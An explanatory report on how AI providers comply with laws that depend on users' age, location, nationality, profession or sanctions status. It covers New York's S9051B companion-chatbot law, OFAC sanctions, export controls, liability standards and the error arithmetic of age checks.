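# How AI providers comply with legal restrictions on users whose age, location, nationality, profession or sanctions status they cannot verify

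## User attributes in law and what a provider can see

Some laws and government orders on artificial intelligence apply to a service only when certain people use it. A company that runs a chatbot may owe children a duty that it does not owe adults, or may be allowed to serve Americans but not foreigners. A user attribute is the fact about a person or organisation on which such a rule depends. Five attributes recur: age, location, nationality, profession and sanctions status. The provider, the company that offers the service, seldom knows any of them directly. Instead, it has an account, a network address and the text of a request.

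Suppose a chatbot receives this message: "Last week I told you about my panic attacks. They're back. What should I do tonight?" A useful reply would draw on last week's conversation, which is a problem if the sender is 16 and in New York. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on companion chatbots, lists the use of health information more than twelve hours old as a feature that is unsafe for minors, meaning anyone under 18. Its effective date is January 1, 2027. A 30-year-old in the same building may have the feature once the chatbot's operator has checked her age by a permitted method.

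Now suppose the sender is a Canadian citizen using a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government had just ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Or the sender might be a therapist in Illinois who has pasted in a client's words to prepare for a session. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to keep therapy in the hands of qualified professionals. It has a separate category, "administrative support", for tasks that assist a licensed professional, so whether a request can belong in that category depends on who sends it.

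Last, the sender may be at work, using an account that belongs to a sanctioned company. US persons generally may not deal with anyone on the main sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), the ban also covers some unlisted firms because of who owns them. An employer's status can also affect an employee who is away from work. The *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describe an Indian researcher on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the department's list of restricted parties. Because the organisation still employs him, giving him technology counts as giving it to the organisation. If he had left the organisation, the ordinary rules for India would apply.

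### Location, residence and nationality

The law distinguishes between a user's physical location, residence and nationality, which people often confuse. Physical location is where someone is at the moment of the request. Residence is where they live, and permanent residence is a legal status that a state grants. Nationality roughly means citizenship, though US export rules modify this, as explained later. The law that governs a user's dealings with a provider is not really a fact about the user, because it depends on some mix of these three facts and on what the provider has done.

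Take a French citizen who lives in Brooklyn as a US permanent resident, with a green card, and is spending two weeks in Japan.

Under US export controls, she is not a foreign person. BIS defines a "foreign person" as anyone who is not a US citizen, lawful permanent resident or protected individual (a group that includes refugees and people with asylum), and it treats "foreign national" as a synonym. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the June 2026 order used this definition. The order itself therefore left her free to use Fable 5 despite her French passport, but it did cover a Canadian engineer who had lived in Seattle for ten years on work visas.

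The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, covers a provider with no establishment in the Union if it offers services to people who are in the Union, whatever their citizenship, or monitors their behaviour there. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, gives the example of a bank that operates only in Taiwan and has German citizens living there among its customers. The GDPR does not apply to the bank's handling of their data. By the same reasoning, a French passport alone does not give our traveller GDPR protection in Osaka.

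If the provider has no European establishment, it must also have aimed its service at people in the Union for the GDPR to apply. On the board's reading, the regulation does not cover an Australian on holiday in Germany who opens a news app sold only to Australians, but it does cover an American map app for tourists in Paris and Rome. If the provider has a European establishment and handles the data in the context of that establishment's activities, the GDPR applies regardless of the user's location or nationality, so it would cover the woman in Osaka.

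New York's bill applies based on the user's physical location. If someone uses a companion chatbot while outside the state, the bill treats the conduct as wholly outside it. A 16-year-old who lives in New York therefore loses the bill's protection when he leaves the state and regains it when he returns. A teenager from New Jersey is protected during a school trip to Manhattan.

Sanctions law, by contrast, still applies to her, because OFAC counts permanent residents among the people who must obey its rules wherever they are. The law governing her contract with the provider may instead depend on where she lives. Under an EU rule that the EDPB cites, if a trader directs its business at the country where a consumer habitually lives and the two have chosen no law, that country's law governs the contract. That could mean French law for a resident of Lyon on the same holiday, while for her the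 rule points to the United States.

Some rules require assigning each person a single country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" under the regulations, and BIS assigns it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The bureau's FAQs, which date from before 2013 but agree with the present text, give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain. He counts as British whether he is in Britain, visiting Germany or in the United States. If he later becomes a British citizen and keeps his Indian passport, he still counts as British, because the latest citizenship governs. In doubtful cases BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, which chatbot accounts have no fields for.

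### What reaches the provider

| Signal | Attribute it bears on | Why it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Location | It marks where a connection joins the internet. A virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another place, or an employer's network can put that in another country. |
| Stated birth date | Age | The user typed it. |
| Payment country and name on the card | Residence; the name also allows a search of sanctions lists | A card has a bank's country, not its holder's passport. Names collide, children use parents' cards, and free users have no card on file. |
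| Device signals: language, time zone, phone number | Location and residence | Settings travel with the owner, who can also change them. |
| Usage history | Age, with stray hints of profession | The link is statistical. A teacher who asks about homework every evening resembles a pupil. |

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 by combining how long the account has existed, its usual hours of activity, its patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation. *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem* (Ma, Dumaru and colleagues, 2026) reports that California will require makers of operating systems to supply a user's age bracket by 2027, which will give providers another signal.

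Providers have at least some evidence of a user's age and location, but almost none of nationality or profession. Combining signals helps little when none of them measures the attribute in question. The Canadian engineer in Seattle has an American network address, bank card and phone number. The French traveller has a Japanese network address and a phone set to French. A provider that guessed nationality from these signals would admit the engineer, whom the June order restricted, and refuse the traveller, whom it did not. Asking for the traveller's passport would reinforce the mistake, because the passport is French and her status depends on her green card.

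A restricted user is someone the rule says the provider must not serve, or must not serve in full, and an entitled user is someone it does not restrict. Over-blocking is refusing or limiting entitled users, like the traveller. Evasion is when a restricted user gets the service by hiding or misstating the attribute, as when a 15-year-old boy enters his father's birth date. The engineer has not evaded anything if nobody asked him, but the check has still failed. A provider that counts only evasion will therefore underestimate how many restricted users it serves.

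If a provider stores only the result of an age check, anyone who later uses the record cannot tell whether the check was strong or weak. Ma and colleagues reviewed 85 publications on age checks for children and divided each process they found into the evidence, the component that evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision that follows. A government identity card and a birth date typed by the user can both lead to the same claim, "over the threshold".

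### Access through intermediaries

Much use of AI models comes through an application programming interface (API), where the person typing may have no account with the provider. A developer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, using a key, a string of characters tied to the developer's account, to identify itself. The provider knows whose key it is, who pays the bill and which network address the requests come from, but the text may come from the developer's customer, an employee or software.

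In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, its account of the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig says that controlling logins to the AI platform would not be enough. Companies may also have to control API calls, internal tools with a model inside them, autonomous agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and any other system that routes prompts, code or data to a controlled model. Foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could cause a deemed export by using the model indirectly, or simply because a company system automatically sends their requests to it. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's reply is a release of technology at all, but a company that wants to be safe has to plan as if it were.

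An insurer in Chicago might use a tool that sends software changes to a provider's model for review. A Canadian engineer in Toronto submits a change in the afternoon, and at two in the morning an automated job sends it to the model under the insurer's key, with nobody at a keyboard. The provider sees an American customer, an American billing address and a request from an American data centre, all correct. Nothing in the request shows that the engineer whose work triggered it is a foreign national abroad.

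The insurer may also lack information, such as which model its own tools call, because some integrations adopt a vendor's newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig therefore advises customers to check model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour. Managed services and secondary platforms can add another company between the provider and the user.

The rules also differ on who must do the checking. New York's bill defines the "operator" as whoever provides the companion to a user, which fits an app's developer more naturally than the maker of the underlying model. The developer is also better placed to check, because it has the sign-up data. The bill exempts systems that a business uses internally. The June order went to Anthropic itself and had no such exemption, so it covered even the company's own foreign staff.

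A company can also be an intermediary. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) reported that companies from places Anthropic does not serve, including China, kept getting access, in some cases through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic responded by banning organisations majority-owned by such companies. A subsidiary's registration papers may be genuine, but they show where it is incorporated, and the ban depends on who owns it.

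### Checking an account and checking a request

A provider can check a user's attributes once, when an account opens, or each time a request arrives. The check at account opening can be far more thorough, because it is impractical to ask users for an identity document with every message. But it only establishes facts about the person who was checked, as of that day, while the legal restriction applies to whoever is using the service now.

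When people share an account, the provider can't assume that the details it holds describe the person using it. A mother might prove her age and then hand the tablet to her son. Five engineers of three nationalities might use one team login, for which the provider has only the details of the person who set it up.

Even when an account has a single, honest user, the facts about that user can change. Age is the easiest to track because it changes in one direction and on a known date, though a provider that stored only "under 18" will go on limiting someone who has since become an adult. Location is harder. Someone who commutes from New Jersey to Manhattan enters and leaves the reach of New York's bill every working day, and the EDPB likewise judges whether a person is in the Union at the moment of the offer or the monitoring, however brief. Ownership can change too. A sanctioned party can buy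 a majority stake in a corporate customer the day after that customer passes a check, or the Treasury can add an existing owner to its list. OFAC accordingly mentions controls at customer "onboarding and refresh", meaning that a company should repeat the check from time to time. Records can still be out of date between checks, but for a shorter period.

Checking users on every request works only if each request carries evidence of the attribute being checked. Each request comes with a network address, which gives the provider weak evidence of location. Requests carry no comparable evidence of nationality or profession. Age falls somewhere between, because usage history accumulates. OpenAI revises its age predictions over time, and a new prediction may move an adult's account into the teenage version of ChatGPT until the holder proves their age. However, each prediction applies to an account,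 so if a mother and son share one, the system estimates a single age from both people's use.

### The responses open to a provider

A provider that cannot establish a user's attribute directly has several options. Self-attestation means asking the user and accepting the answer without proof. Geoblocking refuses a service or feature to users who appear to be in a given place. Age estimation infers a person's age from their face or behaviour. Identity verification checks an official document, usually against a live photograph of the person presenting it. Graded capability reduction gives unverified users, or sensitive requests, a weaker or more limited service instead of a refusal. Global withdrawal removes the model or feature for all users because the provider cannot tell which ones are restricted. Anthropic did this on June 12, 2026.

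## How much certainty the law demands

Every one of these responses except global withdrawal will sometimes let a prohibited user through, and laws differ on whether the provider is then liable. Suppose a provider checks a user, finds no problem, and later discovers that it was not allowed to serve her. Under strict liability, it has committed a violation. Under an actual-knowledge standard it has not, because it did not know, and under a duty to use a reasonable method it has not if its check was good enough. A statute can apply one standard to a user's age and another to her location, so a provider has to work out which standard applies to each attribute.

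### Three standards

Under strict liability, a provider is liable even if it did not know of the violation and was not careless. US sanctions are the clearest example. OFAC says it may impose a civil penalty on someone who neither knew nor had reason to know that a transaction was prohibited. If a person on the sanctions list buys a chatbot subscription under a false name with a borrowed card, the American company that serves him has violated sanctions, even if its screening software is good. Export controls work in much the same way. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court read the export rules as allowing civil penalties without proof of knowledge.

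Knowledge still affects the size of a sanctions penalty. Under its enforcement guidelines, OFAC considers whether the company was wilful or reckless, and what it had reason to know from information readily available to it. The maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute is the greater of a few hundred thousand dollars and twice the transaction's value. If the case is not egregious and the company reported itself, the calculation starts at half the transaction's value, or $10 for a $20 subscription. If the case is egregious and the company did not report itself, the calculation starts at the maximum.

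Location data can give a company reason to know that a user is in a sanctioned place. OFAC's *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* (2021) recommends that companies block IP addresses from sanctioned places. It also suggests looking for signs of a disguised address, such as a login from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. A company that logs IP addresses to catch fraud but never compares them with a list of sanctioned territories will have trouble claiming it didn't know.

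The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), which protects children under 13, uses the actual knowledge standard, under which a provider is liable only if it knew the attribute. A general-audience service needs a parent's consent to collect a user's personal information only if it knows that the user is a child. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, such a service need not ask or investigate anyone's age. If it does ask and a user answers "nine", it has actual knowledge. The service does not need a parent's consent when a nine-year-old enters 1990 as her birth year and it has no other knowledge of her age.

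This standard gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. Congress partly addressed the problem with a separate rule for services directed to children, which generally owe the duties regardless of what they know about a particular user. Other legislatures have lowered the knowledge threshold instead. The law firm Fox Rothschild reports that most state laws on companion chatbots protect a minor where the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that the user is under 18.

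Under the third standard, a provider is liable if it does not use a reasonable method of checking, even if every user turns out to be an adult. If it does use one, a wrong result is not a violation.

| What happened | Strict liability | Actual knowledge | Reasonable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check; the user is entitled | No violation | No violation | Violation |
| No check; the user is restricted, and the provider does not know | Violation | No violation | Violation |
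| A good check wrongly passes a restricted user | Violation | No violation | No violation |
| The same, but the provider then learns the truth and carries on | Violation | Violation | Depends on the statute |

### New York's S9051B

S9051B, the New York bill on companion chatbots, combines all three. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which on its face includes a general-purpose assistant. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that this is a reading of the text and that no court or regulator has ruled on it. Customer-service bots are exempt, as are research or technical tools that cannot respond on other topics.

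The law lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature:

- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions;
- outputs claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority;
- outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response;
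- use of health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
- deception of minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
- any other feature simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
- promotion or facilitation of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol;
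- encouragement of secrecy, self-isolation or avoidance of professional help;
- optimising for engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails;
- sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material.

Some of these features are hard to defend, but others are ordinary parts of a useful assistant, so it matters a lot which users lose them. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. A child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may be barred from using the earlier conversation to warn her.

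Under section 1801, an operator may provide these features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The law defines a covered minor as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18.

An unchecked 40-year-old meets the first condition, because she is an adult, but fails the second. An unchecked 16-year-old also meets the first, because the operator does not know his age, and fails the second. The operator must withhold the features from both, so for this purpose it must treat every unchecked user as a minor. According to the governor's press release, which Bot Mutiny quotes, companies may not offer the features to any user without having "first confirmed the user is not a minor".

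Suppose both of them take a permitted check. The woman passes and gets the features. If the boy passes too, by mistake, the operator may give them to him until it learns his real age. From then on he is a covered minor and the first condition fails. A parent cannot waive the restriction. The law is stricter on this point than New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised social media feeds for minors but lets a parent consent to them.

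S9051B does not define actual knowledge, and regulators can define the term broadly. *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe* (2025) summarises the definition in New York's proposed rules under the SAFE for Kids Act. One way a company could "know" a user's age was by holding data for commercial purposes that would reveal the age if someone ran an age check on it. Under that definition, a chatbot company that mined conversations for advertising could "know" many users' ages even if no employee had looked at the data.

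**Permitted methods.** Section 1801 takes its list of methods from article 45 of the General Business Law, the SAFE for Kids Act. The attorney general released the Act's final rules in July 2026. ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes three categories of methods: age estimation, checks of official identification or records, and inference from other verified information, such as data linked to a validated email address. An accredited third party must test and certify each method every year. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* adds that at least one method must work without a government ID, both for the original check and for an appeal.

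Unusually, New York's age-assurance rules set numerical limits on error. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the maximum share of minors whom a method may wrongly pass as adults: 0.1% up to age 7, 1% from 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. The method must also catch at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it. The limits on wrongly passing minors exclude inconclusive results and users who refuse to provide the data. So if 1,000 17-year-olds take a certified check and all get a definite result, the method may wrongly pass up to 150 of them as adults and still meet the standard.

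Those rules take effect on January 25, 2027, 24 days after S9051B, and Section 1804 sets interim requirements for the gap. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either does not rely on a government ID or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator. It may accept self-declaration only from users who say they are minors, because a teenager can easily claim to be an adult.

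It is unclear how long the interim requirements last. They apply to the extent that the attorney general's chatbot rules "or" the article 45 rules are not in effect. If the article 45 rules alone are enough to displace the interim requirements, those requirements last for those 24 days. If both sets of rules must be in effect, the interim requirements continue until the attorney general writes chatbot rules, which the law allows but does not require. A cautious operator would choose methods that satisfy both the interim requirements and the article 45 rules.

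The law applies to users physically present in New York, whether or not the operator knows they are there, and it approves no method of checking location. A teenager in Albany whose VPN makes him appear to be in Ohio is still a user in New York. If the operator relied on his network address and left the features on without an age check, it has breached section 1801 as written. The text therefore imposes strict liability for location, which is odd given how carefully it treats age. An operator could avoid this by checking ages everywhere. Otherwise, it depends on the attorney general's restraint and the court's power to set a penalty below the maximum.

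Only the attorney general can sue. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation (the SAFE for Kids Act allows up to $5,000, according to PRIVO's *New York's SAFE for Kids Act*). She can also seek damages, the company's profits from the violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If each unchecked user counts as one, an operator that leaves the features on for 1,000 unchecked New Yorkers risks up to $25 million. If each output counts as one, the exposure is far larger. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether even one unexpected output could make an operator liable.

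*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) both repeat the January start date in the bill's text. Bot Mutiny saw a news report that gave June 1, 2027, could not reconcile it with the text, and pointed to the governor's approval memo as a possible source of a change. Such memos sometimes record amendments that the Legislature has agreed to pass in its next session, so the June date could be correct. Until an amendment passes, operators have to plan for January. A June start would leave the interim period with little practical importance, because the article 45 rules would already be in force.

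### The Business Council's objection

The Business Council, a lobby group for New York employers, opposed the bill. Its memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), argues that the age-check duty contradicts the bill's own "actual knowledge" standard. The definition of a covered minor suggests that duties begin when the operator knows it is dealing with a child, but Section 1801 requires the operator to check the age of every user, including adults, before it provides any listed feature.

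The memo addresses an earlier version of the law, which let injured users sue for punitive damages and called the products "advanced chatbots". The signed law drops both but keeps the knowledge-based definition and the duty to check, so the objection still deserves an answer.

The two conditions are joined by "and", and an operator can meet both, so they do not contradict each other. Both are also needed. Without the duty to check, New York would have COPPA's standard, and an operator's best course would be never to ask users their age. If the definition of a covered minor did not require knowledge, every 17-year-old whom a certified check wrongly passed would be a violation, even though the state's own rules let a check wrongly pass up to 15% of 17-year-olds. The knowledge standard protects an operator that has checked honestly and got a wrong answer, but not one that never checked.

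The Business Council makes a stronger case about the law's effect. A company cannot safely stay ignorant of its users' ages, even though the definition alone suggests it can. Fox Rothschild seems right that the law uses "actual knowledge" terminology while shifting the burden toward affirmative age checks. Adults who never wanted an AI companion will have to prove their age to use an assistant that remembers a medical condition they mentioned last week.

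The drafting is also flawed. The operator must determine that the user "is not a covered minor", but a covered minor is defined as a user whom the operator *knows* to be a minor. Read literally, this requires the operator to determine only whether it already knows that the user is a minor. Section 1804 refers instead to determining a user's "minor or adult status", which suggests that the operator must find out whether the user is actually a minor. A court would very probably read section 1801 the same way, but the Legislature could have avoided the question by writing "minor" instead of "covered minor".

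The Business Council separately complains that the bill imposes strict liability on chatbots that deceive nobody. A chatbot that discloses in every conversation that it is an AI could still breach the rule on flattery. This is also true of the signed version, where most of the listed features depend on what the chatbot outputs, whether or not the operator intended or knew of it. An operator with an excellent age check can therefore still be liable for a single fawning reply to a user it knows is 15.

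### California and the United Kingdom

California initially made extra protection for minors depend on what the operator knows. SB 243, its law on companion chatbots passed in 2025, gives that protection to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must tell such a user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The law does not require the operator to find out which users are minors.

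Another California law of 2025, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to supply users' age brackets to app developers by 2027. It treats a developer that receives a bracket as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. Yet the bracket is based on whatever age or birth date the account holder entered when setting up the device, which nobody has proved. This approach costs developers much less than New York's, but it gives less protection to a child whose device carries a false birth date.

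In September 2026, California added a third law, SB 1119. According to Levy, it requires developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa says it generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so a company whose chatbot misbehaves can point to the process it followed. New York offers no such defence for outputs, so a good compliance programme built for California may be little help there.

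The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to New York's position on unchecked users. It was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another. Under section 35, a provider may conclude that children cannot access its service only if it uses age verification or age estimation and, as a result, children cannot normally get in. A provider that does not check therefore cannot assume that its users are adults. Where the Act requires checks to keep children away from pornography, they must be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, and a user's own statement of their age does not count.

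The phrase "not normally able" allows for some failures, but Parliament did not say how many. Ofcom, the regulator, says in its guidance that a method should be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, but sets no minimum scores. Biometric Update argues that British and European regulators will eventually have to define "highly effective" in numbers, as New York has. A number gives providers a fixed target, but it also requires the state to say publicly how many 17-year-olds it expects to get through.

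### Liability for a fact nobody could know

Many objections to these laws rest on the idea that nobody should be liable for a fact they could not know. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is unfair to penalise someone for a breach that they could not have avoided.
2. A provider can avoid serving a restricted user only if it can tell that the user is restricted.
3. For some attributes, the provider cannot tell.
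4. So it is unfair to penalise the provider for serving restricted users who have those attributes.

The first premise is attractive, and the third is sometimes true, as with the nationality of the Canadian engineer in Seattle.

The second premise is the weak point, because a provider chooses whether to serve unchecked users at all. A provider that does not know which users are 16 can still keep a restricted feature from them by withholding it from everyone who has not passed a check. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) proposed this in its comments on New York's social media rules. Platforms would turn off personalised feeds and night-time notifications for everyone, and would determine a user's age only when that user asked to turn them on. EPIC's concern was privacy, since fewer checks mean less personal data, but its proposal also shows that a company can comply without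 knowing the age of most of its users.

A defender of the providers might fairly warn against taking this reply too far, because the caution mostly burdens users who are entitled to the service. An adult who declines an age check loses the restricted feature even though the law allows her to use it. How much that matters depends on the feature. Losing the chatbot's flattery is arguably an improvement, but losing its memory of her allergy is worse, and if the restriction covers a whole model, she loses access to the model.

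How much certainty the law demands also depends on whether a usable check exists. Several exist for age, so an operator that doesn't use one has made a business decision. For nationality, Anthropic had no quick check in June 2026 and could obey the order only by serving nobody. A provider in that position still has a choice, but a very limited one.

The argument from ignorance still holds when a restricted user has beaten the best check available, because the provider could have prevented the breach only by also shutting out entitled users who had passed the same check. Strict liability penalises the provider anyway. Its defenders usually say that the threat of a penalty pushes companies to improve their checks, and that regulators can reduce the penalty for those that tried, as OFAC does under its guidelines. That may be good enough for sanctions, where a company can report a $20 mistake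 and expect leniency, but it is a poor fit for a law with penalties of $25,000 per violation and no published formula for reducing them. New York protects operators when a permitted age check fails, and it could have done the same for location.

### The constitutional limit on burdening adults

In the United States, the First Amendment limits how far a legislature can burden adults' speech to protect children. The Supreme Court's first major decision on this limit online was *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The Communications Decency Act had made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to people under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it. The Court struck those provisions down. Most speakers then had no workable way to check a reader's age, so the law would in practice have suppressed speech that adults had a right to send and receive.

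The Court rejected the government's argument that the Act's knowledge requirement protected adults by punishing only speakers who knew that a minor would receive the message. In a chat room of a hundred people, a speaker might well know that at least one was under 18, and would then have to withhold the message from the other ninety-nine. Anyone who disliked a discussion could also end it by announcing that his 17-year-old was present. A knowledge requirement therefore does not guarantee that adults can speak freely, at least where everyone in a room receives the same message. A chatbot mostly avoids this problem because it answers each user separately.

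In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that the state may keep such material from minors, who have no right to it, and that this power includes the power to demand proof of age. It considered the burden on adults incidental and therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that no less restrictive means would work as well.

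The ban on sexually explicit outputs is the easiest part of S9051B to defend under *Paxton*, at least where the material is obscene for minors. The bans on opinions, flattery and claims of friendship are much harder to defend, since minors generally have a right to hear such things from a human speaker. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. If a chatbot's flattery is speech, New York's rule requiring every adult to prove their age to receive it may well have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

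In December 2025, a federal trial judge in Texas declined to extend *Paxton* to app stores. The judge temporarily blocked a state law that required them to verify every user's age, and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind courts in New York, but an age check for a general-purpose assistant looks more like the bookshop check than the pornography-site check in *Paxton*.

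The state's best answer may be that it is regulating the design of a product. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. That case concerned liability for a death, not an age-check law. No court had ruled on S9051B when Bot Mutiny reviewed it two days after the signing, but Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, has already said that the law's language is vague and raises First Amendment concerns.

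## Why imperfect checks block the wrong people

An age check's burden on adults depends on how often the check is wrong and what share of the people taking it are children. The same is true of checks on any other user attribute. A miss occurs when the provider serves a restricted user, and a false alarm occurs when it blocks an entitled one. New York's ceilings on wrongly passed minors, for example, limit misses.

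Engineers more often call these errors false negatives and false positives, but those terms are easy to mix up. In *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, McIlroy-Young (2025) defines a false positive as a user wrongly classed as under age, then lists faked webcam images as a source of false positives, even though these let children in. McIlroy-Young also counts some cases as false alarms even though the software has made no wrong estimate. If a photo is too dark or blurred for the software to be confident, the developer will probably reject the user anyway.

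### When blocking costs less than serving

Suppose a provider considers everything it knows about a user and puts the probability that she is restricted at *p*. Let *L* be the cost of serving a restricted user and *B* the cost of blocking an entitled one. Serving her has an expected cost of *pL*, and blocking her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

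Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *B*) > *B*, so the provider should block when

*p* > *B* / (*L* + *B*)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this standard machine learning result to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If *L* equals *B*, the provider should block anyone who is more likely than not to be restricted. If *L* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 1%, and the provider should block even a user who is 98% likely to be entitled. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and the provider blocks everyone who might be restricted. If it can't rule anyone out, it withdraws the service from all users.

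Suppose blocking an entitled user loses the provider a $20 subscription, and serving a restricted user always brings a $25,000 penalty. The threshold is then about 0.08%, or one in 1,251. If the provider expects the authorities to penalise only one violation in a hundred, *L* falls to $250 and the threshold rises to 7.4%. The likelihood of enforcement therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty.

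*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the formula. It needs accurate probabilities, which overconfident software does not supply, and it forces a decision in every case, however uncertain. A provider can often put off the decision by asking for more evidence. A further check that never erred and cost a fifth of *B* would be worth running whenever that cost was less than both *pL* and (1 − *p*)*B*. If *L* is 99 times *B*, the check would be worth running for every user whose probability of being restricted is between about 0.2% and 80%.

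A further check that costs more than *B* is never worth running. A provider that would spend $30 reviewing documents to keep a $20 subscription does better to refuse the customer. Smith and Poplin (2023), in *Keeping Sanctions "Smart"*, describe how banks often drop even legal transactions that are worth less than the cost of making sure they comply with US sanctions.

### What a flag means when few users are restricted

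Two hypothetical services each have 1,000,000 users and use a check that catches 90% of restricted users and wrongly flags 5% of permitted users. At the first service, 10% of users are restricted, which might be realistic for minors on a chatbot. At the second, 0.1% are restricted, which is probably still higher than the real share of users on a sanctions list.

| | 10% restricted | 0.1% restricted |
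|---|---|---|
| Restricted users caught | 90,000 | 900 |
| Restricted users missed | 10,000 | 100 |
| Entitled users wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,950 |
| Entitled share of everyone flagged | 33% | 98% |
| Restricted share of everyone who passes | 1.2% | 0.01% |

Both services wrongly flag 5% of entitled users, but the chance that a flag is correct differs greatly between them. At the service where 0.1% of users are restricted, there are 999 entitled users for each restricted one, so the check wrongly flags about 50 entitled users for every restricted user. For half of the flags there to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.09% of entitled users.

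If *L* is 99 times *B*, a provider should block any user who is more than 1% likely to be restricted. A flagged user at that service is 1.8% likely to be restricted, so the provider blocks all 50,850 flagged users, even though about 98% of them are not restricted.

At the service where 10% of users are restricted, even a user who has passed the check is 1.2% likely to be restricted, so the provider's cheapest option is to block everyone, including the 855,000 entitled users who passed. If the check caught 92% of restricted users instead of 90%, that probability would drop to 0.9% and the provider would serve everyone who passed. A small improvement in a check can therefore give access to people it had already classified correctly.

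### Retries

A provider can reduce false alarms by letting flagged users try again, but restricted users can try again too. Suppose a restricted user has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, regardless of earlier results. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 65%.

| Attempts allowed | Restricted users who eventually pass | Entitled users still blocked |
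|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 41% | less than 0.0001% |
| 10 | 65% | practically none |

Entitled users get nearly all the benefit of retrying from the second attempt. At the service where 10% of users are restricted, allowing a second attempt cuts the number of entitled users wrongly blocked from 45,000 to 2,250, but raises the number of restricted users who get through from 10,000 to 19,000. Further attempts mostly help restricted users.

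Since December 10, 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety (2026), found that some platforms let users attempt the same age check ten or more times, although recommended practice is no more than five.

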